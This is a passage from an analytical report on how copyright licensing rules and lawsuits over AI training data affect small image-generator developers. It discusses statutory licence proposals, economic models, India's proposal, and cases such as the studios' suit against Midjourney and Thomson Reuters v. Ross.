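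Fees based on usage would also be hard to apply to open-weight models. Meta told the Copyright Office that no company could afford fees based on what other people do with its models, and that even tracking this would not be feasible. Meta was defending its own interests, but the objection also applies to small image developers that publish their models, such as Stability AI. They would have to restrict their models or find another basis for payment.

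Copyright owners can also refuse to license their work. Stout and colleagues describe how Ross Intelligence, the legal research start-up that closed during a copyright suit, asked Thomson Reuters for a licence, but Thomson Reuters declined because it did not want to help a potential competitor. Ross got its training material through another company, and a court later ruled that its copying was not fair use. Getty and Adobe might have the same reason to refuse, since both own picture libraries and sell image generators. Techdirt's *U.S. Copyright Office's Draft Report On AI Training Errs On Fair Use* warns more generally that relying on private licences would increase the market power of large media companies. The Copyright Alliance wants licensing to remain voluntary, which would let owners refuse a start-up while licensing to Google.

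Enforcement may be unequal too. Peters says that suing every company that trained on Getty's pictures would be prohibitively expensive, even for Getty. He chose to sue Stability AI, a small developer. A duty that applies to every developer will put pressure only on the firms that copyright owners decide to pursue and on those that comply without being sued.

### Developers in other countries

Large AI companies often warn that a licensing duty would drive them abroad. The Copyright Alliance calls this a scare tactic, because they would still want American customers, and points out that AI companies already adapt to EU rules to do business there. In another article, *Setting the Record Straight About America’s Copyright and AI Policy*, the Alliance argues that treating training as fair use would hand American creative work to the rest of the world for free.

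But copyright is territorial, so a developer that copies pictures in Japan doesn't depend on American fair use. If the United States required licences and Japan did not, American developers would pay and Japanese ones could keep training for free. The Alliance's argument works only if other countries require licences too, or if the United States applies its rule to foreign models sold there.

If developers had to pay for training pictures only when they trained at home, small developers would probably be hurt most, because they find it harder to train abroad. Larger competitors could train elsewhere and sell the finished product in the same market, subjecting small domestic firms to the undercutting that Peters complains about.

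The UK government's second option would avoid this by holding models trained abroad to the same standard. Selling to UK customers would then require licences, which makes the Alliance's point about market access much stronger.

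## The argument for a licence set by law, and what economic models show

Both arguments so far assume that a developer either trains for free or buys licences from owners, but some economists and lawyers think there are other options. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, count about 280 licensing deals between copyright owners and AI companies as of April 2026, but doubt that either blanket fair use or a strict duty to get consent can last. They would have AI agents bargain for each creator. Others would skip most of the bargaining and offer every developer the same licence on the same terms.

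### How such a licence would work

Under a statutory licence, the law permits every developer to train on copyrighted works, and the developer pays a regulated royalty. *The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, proposes a version in which each AI firm would pay a percentage of its sales. An independent authority would set the percentage, weighing the interests of creators, AI firms and the people who use AI. A central body would collect the money, deduct its costs and pass the rest to creators, who could not withdraw their works. Peukert wants the lowest rate that still gives creators enough reason to produce new work, because paying for existing pictures does not create more of them.

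The timing of the payment matters a lot to a small developer. In a talk in November 2025, printed in Silicon Flatirons' *AI and the Future of Copyright Politics* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Pamela Samuelson said that some of her European colleagues would tax the use of works in training and others the sale of AI services. A start-up would owe a tax on training before it had any customers, but would owe nothing under a tax on sales until it had revenue.

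Other proposals leave owners more control. *Extended Collective Licensing for Use of Copyrighted Works for Machine Learning* (Axhamn, 2025) considers extended collective licences for AI training. Under such a licence, a collecting society that represents many owners signs a contract, and the law extends it to owners who never joined, usually with a right to withdraw. The Foundation for American Innovation's *When Fair Use Fails* (2025) proposes a licence that would apply only if private negotiation had failed, and only to valuable works whose producers would otherwise restrict access. Owners could still opt out. One aim is to stop firms with early deals or large private libraries from locking in their advantage.

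Some voluntary schemes already exist. Public Knowledge describes one called Real Simple Licensing, in which websites publish their terms in a standard form and a collective organisation negotiates and collects royalties for them. Gervais and Finlay (2026), in *Collective Management*, call collecting societies "uniquely equipped" to help creators earn money from their rights, though their publisher, the Copyright Clearance Center, sells such licences.

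A compulsory licence is the surest way to give a start-up the same terms as Google. A voluntary collecting society might offer volume discounts or concentrate on its biggest customers, unless competition law or its own rules prevent this.

### Whether the models include small developers

Economists have compared copyright rules using models, which are simplified markets described by equations. A model can show how a rule affects small and large developers only if it includes developers of different sizes, or at least lets firms enter and leave the market.

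Peukert's model has users, creators and one AI firm. The firm's product is worth more to users if it trains on a broad range of works and if new works keep arriving. He writes this value, A, as:

A = σ^γ × D × μ^m

D is the stock of existing works, and σ is the share of them that the firm can use. μ is the flow of new works divided by the flow needed to replace those that go out of date, and cannot exceed 1. The exponents γ and m measure how much gaps in the data and old data, respectively, harm the product.

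The key assumption is that creators produce less when AI firms use their work without paying. Some of the evidence comes from Unsplash, a photography site, where uploads fell by about 20 per cent after it released images for commercial AI use. Peukert also cites a fall of 21 per cent on another platform, but he accepts that these studies cannot show why creators cut back.

In the model, a copyright exception lets the firm use all existing work but reduces the supply of new work. Adding an opt-out also reduces the share of existing work the firm can use. Private licensing pays creators but covers fewer works, because finding and negotiating with each owner is expensive. A statutory licence covers everything and pays for new work. Using figures based on the real AI market where he could find them, Peukert estimates the total yearly benefit to society at $98.8 billion under a statutory licence,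 $84.6 billion under private licensing, $79.8 billion under an exception and $73.9 billion under an exception with an opt-out. He says the statutory licence does best under most assumptions, though high administrative costs or weak competition can make a royalty close to zero the better choice. He stresses that the numbers are illustrations, not policy advice.

The royalty that produces the best result takes nearly half of what users pay, though Peukert calls it modest. Creators receive about $2.2 billion and the AI firm keeps about $2.3 billion. The firm can bear this royalty because the model leaves out its spending on staff and computing power.

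The model has only one AI firm, so it has no small developers, and no firm can enter the market or go out of business. Peukert represents competition as a number between 0 and 1 that he sets in advance. He shows that a royalty does less harm in a competitive market, but the model cannot show whether a royalty makes the market more or less competitive. His result is evidence that statutory licensing may be good for society as a whole, but not that it helps small developers.

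Gans (2026), in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, favours a different solution, a rule applied after the fact, as fair use is. His model assumes that there is too much original content for AI providers and the content's owners to negotiate over. Whether full copyright or no copyright is better then depends on how much AI would harm the owners and how much their content improves the AI. A rule applied after the fact can do better than either on average, because a court can take account of what actually happened.

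Gans's results concern the quality of content and of AI training, not which developers survive. A 2024 version of the paper distinguished small AI models from large ones by whether the developer could negotiate with the owners of its training data, not by the developer's wealth. An after-the-fact rule also exposes a start-up to the cost of lawsuits again.

Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026), in *Market Design for AI*, argue that free use and strong copyright both fail. In their model, one AI firm sets the prices it will pay for training content, and creators then decide how much effort to make. If the firm can take works for free, creators have little reason to make good ones. Strong copyright does not solve this even when negotiating costs nothing, because a dominant buyer can hold prices down. The most original creators lose most, since the firm prefers typical work. When the model is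 extended over time, people rely more on AI as it improves, their work becomes more alike, and the AI trained on that work gets worse.

Their remedy is an intermediary that bargains for all creators together and pays each according to their contribution. This restores the best outcome if the intermediary has all the information it needs. They present it as a benchmark rather than a finished policy. The model has no rival developers, and its assumption of a powerful buyer fits Google much better than a start-up. An intermediary strong enough to bargain with Google could dictate terms to a firm with ten employees, so small developers would need a separate guarantee of fair terms.

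*Generative AI and Copyright* (Yang and Zhang, 2024, revised December 2025) studies how the best rule changes as training data runs out. Its two-period model has a regulator, one AI company and creators with different levels of skill. The most skilled creators work by hand, those in the middle use the company's AI, and the least skilled create nothing. While older data is plentiful, free training helps everyone, because the AI improves and the creators who use it earn more. Once data is scarce, the company depends on new human work, and free training can discourage people from producing it, which can also make the AI worse.

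Yang and Zhang give video generators as an example of plentiful data and large language models as an example of scarce data. Image generators may fall somewhere in between. Yang and Zhang represent competition by assuming that the company makes its product as attractive as it can without running at a loss. This imitates pressure from rivals, but the model includes no rivals that could gain or lose customers.

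Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, model one platform, similar to Shutterstock or Adobe Stock, that sells two creators' work alongside AI trained on it. When the platform must share its AI revenue, both creators earn more, but the platform raises the price of their work, and the weaker creator ends up supplying only training data. Consumers and the platform are worse off. This model also has only one developer and includes other AI services only as a fixed alternative for customers.

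### A rough test of who could stay in business

None of these models includes competition between small and large AI developers, so none can show whether a statutory licence would help the small ones. For a rough idea, suppose a developer spends $10 million a year on staff and computing. The table shows the revenue it would need to break even under different rules. The legal bill and the flat fee are invented.

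| Rule | Revenue needed to break even |
|---|---|
| Free training, no lawsuits | $10 million |
| Free training, $10 million a year in legal costs | $20 million |
| Private licence, flat fee of $50 million a year | $60 million |
| Statutory licence at 5% of revenue | $10.5 million |
| Statutory licence at 49% of revenue | $19.6 million |

A statutory licence at 5 per cent costs the small developer little more than free training without lawsuits. At 49 per cent, roughly the rate in Peukert's main calculation, it is almost as heavy a burden as the $10 million legal bill. So a statutory licence could help or hurt small developers, depending on the rate.

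The table also assumes that prices stay the same. If every developer paid the royalty, they could all raise their prices, but a large developer that gives its image generator away with other products might choose not to. The table does not count output claims, which a training licence would not prevent.

### Objections to a licence set by law

One objection is that an authority would get the price wrong. Peukert accepts that nobody knows precisely how much extra data is worth or how far creators respond to payment. He thinks it is safer to set the rate slightly too high than too low, because a high rate raises prices a little, while a low rate leaves too little money for new work. But the model behind this advice assumes that the AI firm cannot close. A high rate could force a start-up with thin margins to close, so for small developers a rate that is too high may be the worse mistake. A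 lower rate for small firms would reduce this risk.

Owners also object to losing the right to refuse. Stephens (2026), in *Litigation vs. Licensing for AI Training*, opposes payment on terms set by the government instead of the market. Peukert replies that an owner who withdraws a work ignores the harm to everyone else, since AI with gaps in its training data is less useful. He thinks society gains if owners have less bargaining power. This is a reasonable reply to an owner who wants a higher price, but it barely addresses the objection of an illustrator who doesn't want AI trained on her drawings at any price.

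A right to opt out would meet her objection, but it would make the licence less useful to small developers. Peukert notes that a small number of owners, such as stock photography websites, account for most use of existing opt-out tools. If these owners opted out of the licence, they could keep selling their pictures privately to whichever developers paid most. They could also refuse to license to a start-up that competed with them, as Thomson Reuters refused Ross Intelligence.

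According to Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* (2026), a statutory licence for AI training may also breach international copyright treaties, and an extended collective licence would be a better compromise. The treaties allow exceptions only in special cases that do not conflict with normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably harm the owner.

A licence set by law would also be hard to administer. Samuelson pointed out in her Silicon Flatirons talk that training data includes the work of almost everyone who has ever posted online. Even for books, old publishing contracts may not make clear whether the author or the publisher holds the rights for AI training. Paying everyone even 50 cents would be very expensive, and the United States has little experience of collective licensing outside music. Sag argues that such schemes cannot work at the scale of the internet.

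Peukert hopes that software can handle much of the administration. His example is YouTube's Content ID, which finds copyrighted material in users' videos and lets the owner block the video or earn money from it. It had handled hundreds of millions of claims by 2021. He would use data to estimate how to divide the money, since he doesn't expect the licensing system to track every work. In his main calculation, administrative costs are $243 million, about 11 per cent of royalties. Whether or not that is realistic, the cost would come mostly out of creators' payments. A start-up that pays a fixed percentage of its sales would pay the same however inefficient the system was.

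### Whether it could happen

Samuelson finds collective licensing attractive but doesn't see how the United States would adopt it. She thinks Congress is too dysfunctional to pass a compulsory licence. A court rejected the Google Books settlement, which would have created a collective licence, so she doubts that class action settlements will work. A licence ordered by a court would cover only the parties to the case. That leaves voluntary licensing, but publishers and the Authors Guild think they would need an exemption from antitrust law to set prices together.

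Official policy in the United States and Europe has so far leaned towards voluntary schemes. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress leave fair use to the courts and explore voluntary licensing, according to Jurcys and Fenwick. The same month, the European Parliament passed a resolution urging the European Commission to make voluntary collective licensing easier, although the study Parliament had commissioned from Peukert recommended a statutory licence.

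Samuelson, like Desai and Riedl, worries that a new licensing mandate would favour firms that had already trained for free. This is a serious problem for a levy on training. A royalty on sales could avoid much of it by also applying to models trained before the law changed.

She also said that AI companies need data more than rights, a point that applies to any of these schemes. Neither a statutory licence nor fair use would by itself oblige a photo agency to hand over its files.

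A country that adopts a licence on its own also has to deal with developers that train elsewhere. According to Tushnet's notes, *Panel 6* (2026), a speaker at an April 2026 conference warned that no national scheme can avoid this problem. A royalty on sales within the country would be harder to escape than a levy on training there.

### India's proposal

In December 2025 a committee appointed by the Indian government proposed a mandatory licence for AI training. Developers could train on any copyrighted work they could lawfully access, and owners could not refuse. A single body would collect the royalties and distribute them to owners. A government-appointed committee would set the rate as a share of revenue, and developers would pay only once they earned money from their AI. Developers that had already trained on copyrighted works would have to pay too.

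This design would probably suit start-ups better than private licensing. They would have no advance fee and no owners to negotiate with, and older rivals would not get their training data for free. However, the committee did not fix a rate, so a start-up could not tell whether it would be closer to the 5 per cent or the 49 per cent in the table. It would also still have to pay for access to private picture collections, because of the condition of lawful access.

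The proposal has not become law. The committee said a second paper would follow within two months, but it had not prepared one by early October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

The Delhi High Court has ruled in the first Indian case about training a language model on copyrighted material, which the news agency ANI brought against OpenAI. Srinivas and Vinu (2026), in *Not Memory, Just Retrieval*, call the result a narrow escape for OpenAI. Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that the court said an injunction would harm ChatGPT's users and the development of language models in India. It also held that developing such models would not be economically viable if developers needed licences from many sources. The committee's single licence was meant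 to avoid that problem. But if Indian courts let developers train without paying, they will have little reason to support a royalty.

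## Do lawsuits fall harder on small developers?

Jing expects copyright owners to sue wealthy AI companies and mostly leave small ones alone. Across AI as a whole, the record fits that fairly well. The website Chat GPT Is Eating the World had counted 46 US copyright suits against AI companies by the end of June 2025 in its *Master list of lawsuits v. AI* (2024), which it keeps updating, and 138 by 29 August 2026 in its *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026). The defendants include Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic.

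The main suits against image and video generators look different, because most of the defendants are small.

| Claimant and defendant | Filed | Claim | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah Andersen and other illustrators v. Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway (US) | January 2023 | Training | Pending in August 2026 |
| Getty Images v. Stability AI (UK) | January 2023 | Model is an infringing copy | Getty lost in November 2025; Court of Appeal heard its appeal in November 2026 |
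| Getty Images v. Stability AI (US) | February 2023, new suit in August 2025 | Mainly training | Pending in December 2025 |
| Illustrators v. Google (US) | April 2024 | Training | Pending in March 2026 |
| Disney and Universal v. Midjourney (US) | June 2025 | Training and output | Discovery under way in September 2026 |
| Warner Bros. v. Midjourney (US) | September 2025 | Training and output | Merged with the Disney case |
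| Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. v. MiniMax (US) | September 2025 | Training and output | Pending in August 2026 |
| Evox Productions v. Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt (US) | 2026 | Training | Early stage |

Google is the only technology giant in the table. Runway makes video generators, DeviantArt is an art-sharing site that added a generator, and MiniMax is a Chinese start-up.

Copyright owners may have chosen these defendants because of the evidence against them, not their size. Stability AI trained on a public list of links, so illustrators and photographers could look for their own pictures in it. A developer that keeps its training data secret is harder to sue. The studios accuse MiniMax of advertising its video generator as "a Hollywood studio in your pocket". A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025)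 said other services can also produce Spider-Man but don't advertise it.

These cases are also slow. *Andersen* is almost four years old, and the law firm Cleary Gottlieb still expected the main motions in it during 2026 (*The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, 2026). *AI Copyright* (Contreras, 2026), a July 2026 summary by a law professor at the University of Utah, lists three US fair use decisions on AI training, all concerning text. Small image developers have therefore paid lawyers for years without learning whether fair use, their main defence, works.

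Stability AI has at least won in Britain so far. Getty dropped its claim over training during the trial because it could not show that the training took place in the UK. The High Court rejected its remaining copyright argument, that the model itself was an infringing copy. Getty appealed on that question, as Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* explains, and the Court of Appeal does not seem to have given judgment by early December 2026. English courts usually order the loser to pay much of the winner's legal costs, so a small developer that wins there can recover part of what it spent. In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, although judges can award fees in copyright cases.

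### Midjourney and the studios

Midjourney's case is the most detailed example of what a small developer has to do after a copyright owner sues. The studios suing it say that Midjourney copied their work to train its models and that its service gives subscribers pictures of Darth Vader, Shrek and other characters. Midjourney answers that training is fair use and that its users decide what to generate. It also says that those users have made more than one billion pictures, most of them unrelated to the studios.

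In an October court filing, Disney, Universal and Midjourney's *Joint Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), Midjourney called itself "a small company with a few dozen employees" and complained that discovery would be lopsided. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are each huge companies with their own records. Midjourney argued that adding Warner Bros. would increase Midjourney's own work by at least half, while Warner Bros. would mostly ask for documents that Disney and Universal wanted anyway.

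The default rules would have let the twelve studio companies send Midjourney up to 300 written questions. The studios offered to accept 75, and Midjourney wanted a limit of 40. The two sides agreed that Midjourney could question 20 of the studios' witnesses under oath, while the studios could question 10 of Midjourney's. Being small can help Midjourney here because it has fewer files and witnesses to produce, but the engineers who have to find those files are probably the same people who build its models.

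The largest known demand is for Midjourney's training data. On 29 September 2026, magistrate judge Joel Richlin approved a procedure that both sides had agreed on, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). Midjourney must copy all the pictures and videos it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model, with their captions, into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers control. A named person must swear that nothing is missing, and the studios can question that person.

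The two sides are splitting the cost of transfer and storage, which may be small. Stable Diffusion's training pictures took up about 80 terabytes, which would cost roughly $1,600 a month to store at a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month. Storing fifty times as much data would cost $80,000 a month. Staff time and lawyers are likely to cost far more.

Some of the legal work is Midjourney's choice. It asked for records of how the studios develop and use AI, arguing that if they also train on other people's work, this suggests that the industry considers it fair. In June 2026 Richlin granted part of the request, as Tushnet's *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026) explains. The studios had to hand over records about consumer AI that features the characters in the case, but not about their internal tools. They could also withhold the prompts that their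 lawyers had tried on Midjourney and left out of the complaint. Tushnet, a law professor, thinks withholding them makes it harder to find out how much effort it takes to get an infringing picture.

Midjourney asked John Kronstadt, the main judge in the case, to review the decision (Grant, *Midjourney strikes back*, 2026). The studios' lead lawyer has called its requests a "fishing expedition". At a hearing in August, Kronstadt questioned whether the limits on discovery were right, suggesting that the studios' use of copyrighted works could bear on licensing markets and fair use (Daily Journal, *Midjourney presses studios for broader AI discovery in copyright case*, 2026). A defendant with less money might not have been able to keep pursuing the requests.

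A March 2026 Supreme Court ruling that limited internet service providers' liability for their customers' infringement may narrow the case against Midjourney. In July Midjourney asked the judge to dismiss the studios' claim that it is liable for contributing to its users' infringement. According to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*, the studios replied that a company can still be liable for intentionally promoting infringement. The judge had not ruled by late September. Even if Midjourney wins this motion, it can't avoid most of the cost, because it will still face claims that it copied the studios' work itself, both in training and in the pictures it produces.

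### What the studios want from Midjourney

Disney and Universal asked the court for an order that would stop Midjourney from copying their works or offering its service without protections against infringement, according to Insurance Journal's *Disney, Universal Sue AI Image Creator Midjourney for Copyright Infringement* (2025). They have not asked the court to close the company. Disney's general counsel, Horacio Gutierrez, said Disney was "bullish on the promise of AI technology" but that "piracy is piracy", according to Inverse.

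Midjourney could probably meet some of these demands. The studios say it blocked some videos of their characters for about two months in 2025 and then removed the block. An order against training on their works could be much more expensive, because Midjourney might have to retrain its models without them.

The damages may be easier for Midjourney to survive than they first appear. US statutory damages depend on the number of works infringed, not the number of copies, so the tens of millions of user prompts involving the studios' characters don't multiply the total. Suppose the studios proved infringement of 500 works, an invented number, though Midjourney said that Warner Bros. alone would add hundreds. At the minimum of $750 each, Midjourney would owe $375,000. At the maximum of $150,000 each, it would owe $75 million, which is 15 per cent of a year's revenue if the $500 million estimate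 is right and 37.5 per cent if revenue is still $200 million. The studios could instead claim Midjourney's profits from infringement, which might come to more.

The court set a deadline of 19 August 2026 for the two sides to try private mediation, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Kronstadt order for Disney v. Midjourney to private mediation* (2025). They were still arranging the transfer of training data six weeks later, so they had evidently not settled.

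### Ross Intelligence

Midjourney has so far kept operating through its lawsuits, but Ross Intelligence, the start-up that the EFF cites as a casualty of copyright, shut down during its own. Three computer science students from the University of Toronto founded Ross to make a search tool that answered plain-language legal questions with passages from court judgments. It raised $13.1 million in total, according to the Law Gazette.

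Ross hired a contractor to write about 25,000 memos to train the tool, each with a legal question and several good and bad answers. The writers based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors at Thomson Reuters write for its Westlaw database. Thomson Reuters sued in the spring of 2020. Ross announced in December that it was closing, and its service ended on 31 January 2021.

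ROSS Intelligence's founders explained its closure in their *Announcement* (2020). They wrote that litigation was expensive and that the suit had left the company "unable to raise another round of funding", although insurance was covering its legal costs. The suit had also made it harder to explore a sale, according to LawNext's *Legal Research Company ROSS to Shut Down* (2020). So Ross ran out of money mainly because investors stayed away, not because of its lawyers' bills. A faster court process might have saved it, but a cheaper one might not have.

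The founders had a reason to blame Thomson Reuters, and nobody can know whether Ross would have found investors without the suit. Other AI companies have raised far more while being sued. Suno, a music generator that the major record companies sued in 2024, raised $250 million in November 2025. MiniMax raised about $600 million by listing in Hong Kong in January 2026, four months after the studios sued it. Both did so during an AI boom, which Ross did not have. Lawsuits may therefore do the most harm to start-ups that investors already doubt.

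Ross continued to fight the lawsuit after it closed, but lost. In February 2025 the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, changed his earlier view and ruled that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that its copying was not fair use, as the ABA Journal reported. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia agreed on 29 September 2026. It was the first ruling by a US appeals court on fair use in AI training, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters’ Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

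Ross is therefore a poor example of a baseless lawsuit destroying a start-up. But it closed more than four years before any court decided that it had infringed, so even a win in 2025 would have come too late to keep it open.

The result in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026) may not carry over to image generators. Judge Montgomery-Reeves, who wrote the appeals court's opinion, treated the dispute as an ordinary copyright case. Ross's tool only found existing passages, and the company set out to replace Westlaw and ran advertisements comparing the two. Image generators produce new pictures, and most of the people whose work they train on don't sell a competing generator. Getty does, so its cases are closer to Ross's. Copyright lawyers expect other courts to face arguments based on the ruling almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling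 May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

### The range of damages in the Evox case

Investors are worried partly because nobody can predict how much a developer might owe. Evox Productions, a car photography company, says that Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt trained on at least 100,000 of its photographs, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*. Statutory damages are limited to $150,000 for each work if the infringement was wilful and $30,000 otherwise.

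Total statutory damages depend heavily on what counts as one work. Under the US Copyright Act, all the parts of a compilation count as a single work when these damages are calculated. If a court treated Evox's whole collection as one compilation, Evox could recover no more than $150,000 in statutory damages. If the court instead treated the photographs of each car as a compilation, and Evox took 50 pictures of each car (an invented figure), there would be 2,000 works.

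| What counts as one work | Works | At $750 | At $30,000 | At $150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each photograph | 100,000 | $75 million | $3 billion | $15 billion |
| Each set of 50 photographs | 2,000 | $1.5 million | $60 million | $300 million |
| The whole collection | 1 | $750 | $30,000 | $150,000 |

The highest figure is 20 million times the lowest. In applying the compilation rule, some US courts ask whether the owner issued the works together, and others ask whether each work has economic value of its own. In 2023 the federal appeals court that covers California, where Evox sued, decided in *VHT v. Zillow* to count about 2,700 photographs of houses separately. That favours Evox, but the result could depend on how it registered and sold its pictures. Evox also can't claim statutory damages for photographs it registered too late.

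Google could easily pay $75 million in damages. The same sum would be a serious loss for Stability AI, which was once worth about $1 billion, and it could not pay $3 billion. However, juries rarely award the maximum for a very large number of works, and a company that cannot pay has some bargaining power in a settlement.

### How large defendants have fared

The largest payment so far came from a large developer, Anthropic, which settled for $1.5 billion. The settlement came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books and avoided possible damages of more than $1 trillion, according to Bloomberg Government. It equalled about a ninth of the $13 billion Anthropic had raised from investors days before announcing the sum. The same payment would equal three years of Midjourney's revenue at the highest estimate, or seven and a half years at the lowest.

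Meta has done better than Anthropic in its copyright litigation, though Contreras notes that Meta still faces a trial on issues other than fair use. Meta could afford to wait for its fair use ruling, but a small developer with an equally good defence might have to settle before a judge considered it.

Defendants rarely publish their legal bills, and the best public figure comes from a copyright owner, the New York Times, which reported spending $10.8 million in 2024 on its lawsuits over generative AI. The same amount would be between 2 and 5 per cent of Midjourney's annual revenue, which would hurt the company but not close it. It would have been more than 80 per cent of all the money Ross ever raised.

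Insurance can cover some of the cost of a lawsuit. It paid for Ross's defence, and Midjourney said in the October 2025 filing that it had claimed on its insurance for the studios' suit. But new firms may find cover harder to get. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for claims related to generative AI.

Large developers have also had trouble getting enough insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that insurers were reluctant to cover OpenAI and Anthropic for the full amount they might owe, and that both companies had considered using investors' money to settle claims. They had that option because they had raised billions. A small developer without insurance would have to pay from its revenue or close.

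The large firms' money also lets them protect their customers. In 2023 Adobe, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI offered business customers indemnities, with conditions such as leaving the built-in filters on. A small developer's indemnity is worth less because the developer might not be able to pay. Indemnities matter most to companies that publish a lot of pictures, such as advertising agencies. Copyright owners rarely sue hobbyists, who make up part of Midjourney's market, so indemnities probably give large firms less of an advantage with them.

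### Suits that ended in licences

Some small developers have bought licences from the owners who sued them, most clearly in music. In June 2024 the three largest record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued the music generators Suno and Udio. By August 2026 Udio had settled with two of the three and Suno with one. Sony and Universal are still suing Suno, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Saylor grants amended scheduling order in Suno case* (2025). The deadline for asking the judge to decide on fair use without a trial has moved back several times and is now January 2027, according to the site's *Summary judgment in UMG Recordings v. Suno pushed back* (2026).

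A lawsuit can therefore leave a small developer in business with a licence, but the licence may change its product. When Udio settled with Universal in October 2025, it stopped letting users download the songs they made and began planning a new licensed service that would keep them on its own platform. This restriction may satisfy a record company that wants to prevent AI songs from competing on streaming services. An image generator could hardly accept it, since most people who make a picture want to use it somewhere else.

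Image developers would also need many more deals than music developers. Three companies control a large share of recorded music, so Udio had only one major opponent left after two settlements. If Midjourney settled with all three studios, it would still face the illustrators in *Andersen* and have no licence from Getty, Evox or millions of photographers. Each settlement would end one lawsuit but do little to prevent others.

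### What it costs to sue

Lawsuits are also expensive for copyright owners, which limits how many developers they can pursue. Craig Peters said in 2025 that Getty was spending millions of dollars on a single court case. Almost four years after Getty first sued Stability AI, it has lost in the High Court and is waiting for the result of its appeal. In the United States it had to abandon its first suit, in Delaware, and start again in California. Getty has far more money than most photographers, yet it has sued only one AI developer.

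The studios have kept their costs down by working together. One law firm, Jenner & Block, filed all three of their suits against Midjourney and MiniMax, so it can reuse much of its research and argument. The illustrators in *Andersen* brought a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of many and their lawyers usually take a share of any award. This lets people sue when they could not otherwise afford to, but the lawyers need a defendant that can pay.

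These costs probably protect the smallest developers. A ten-person start-up with little money is rarely worth suing, which supports Jing's prediction. Stability AI and Midjourney are more exposed because they are well known and have enough money to attract claims, but not enough to absorb them as easily as Google or Meta.

Copyright owners may also sue to stop a competitor. Thomson Reuters could not have expected much money from Ross, which had raised $13.1 million in total, but Ross was trying to take its customers. Getty and Adobe compete with image developers in the same way, and either might think it worthwhile to sue a small rival even if it never collected damages.

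## What earlier legal changes did to small firms

Veoh, a site where anyone could post videos, closed during a lawsuit that it had already won once and would win again. Ross Intelligence also closed during a lawsuit, which it later lost. The disputes over AI training are too recent to have produced much data. Cases like Veoh's and a few statistical studies of earlier legal changes are the best guide to how these disputes may affect small image developers, though none of them closely matches image generation.

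### A win that came too late

The video-sharing site Veoh started in 2004 and raised $70 million from investors such as Goldman Sachs, Time Warner and Intel, according to Digital Trends' *Court Rules Against Universal Music in Veoh Case*. Universal Music sued it in 2007 because users were posting Universal's material without permission. Veoh relied on a US "safe harbour", a rule that protects websites that host users' uploads if they take down infringing files when owners complain. A judge agreed and threw out the suit in September 2009, but Universal appealed. Veoh filed for bankruptcy in February 2010. The appeals court sided with Veoh in December 2011 and again in a revised opinion in March 2013.

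Veoh's founder, Dmitry Shapiro, said defending the lawsuit had cost many millions of dollars. Xconomy's *Veoh Networks’ Dmitry Shapiro Says Litigation “Choked Off Our Oxygen”* (2010) reports that the company shrank sharply in 2009, chiefly to save cash for legal fees. But in a statement quoted in *Web video site Veoh filing for bankruptcy protection* (2010), Shapiro blamed the economy as well as the lawsuit. *Veoh shuts its doors* (Bowman, 2010) describes an overcrowded market with high hosting costs, scarce capital and less advertising money than expected. Techdirt's *Veoh Shuts Down; What Happens To The Lawsuit?* (2010) calls the suit pointless, but adds that "no one was using Veoh".

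YouTube survived a similar suit from the media company Viacom. It had Google's money, which fits the argument that lawsuits favour large firms, but it also had a far bigger audience.

Veoh relied on a fairly precise rule written for sites like its own, and it still needed two years to win in the trial court and more than five to end the case. Image developers can't use that rule against a training claim, because it covers files that users upload, not copies that a developer makes for itself. Fair use is much vaguer, so developers who rely on it can expect to wait at least as long as Veoh did. Midjourney can wait more easily than Veoh could, since it reportedly makes a profit, but a young developer that still depends on investors is in a position closer to Veoh's.

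### Investors after the Napster ruling

For *Copyright and innovation*, Michael Carrier (2012) interviewed 31 chief executives, founders and vice presidents from technology companies, record companies and venture capital firms to study what happened to digital music after a court ordered the song-sharing service Napster to stop infringing. He concluded that the ruling reduced innovation, discouraged negotiation and left a venture capital "wasteland". He also described how the threat of personal liability affected entrepreneurs.

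Investors had a particular reason to worry because record companies sued Napster's backers as well as Napster. The backers settled in 2006 and 2007 for an estimated total of at least $100 million (Lerner and Rafert 2015, *Lost in the Clouds*). The main suits against image generators have so far named developers, not their investors.

Carrier had no comparison group of similar start-ups unaffected by the rulings against Napster. The courts ruled in 2000 and 2001, and Lerner and Rafert note that venture investment of all kinds fell by almost 90 per cent between 2000 and 2002, mainly because internet and telecommunications shares collapsed. Music start-ups would probably have struggled to raise money even without the rulings. Carrier was also asking people to remember events from about ten years earlier. His interviews are good evidence that founders and investors feared copyright suits, but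 they can't show how much the rulings reduced investment.

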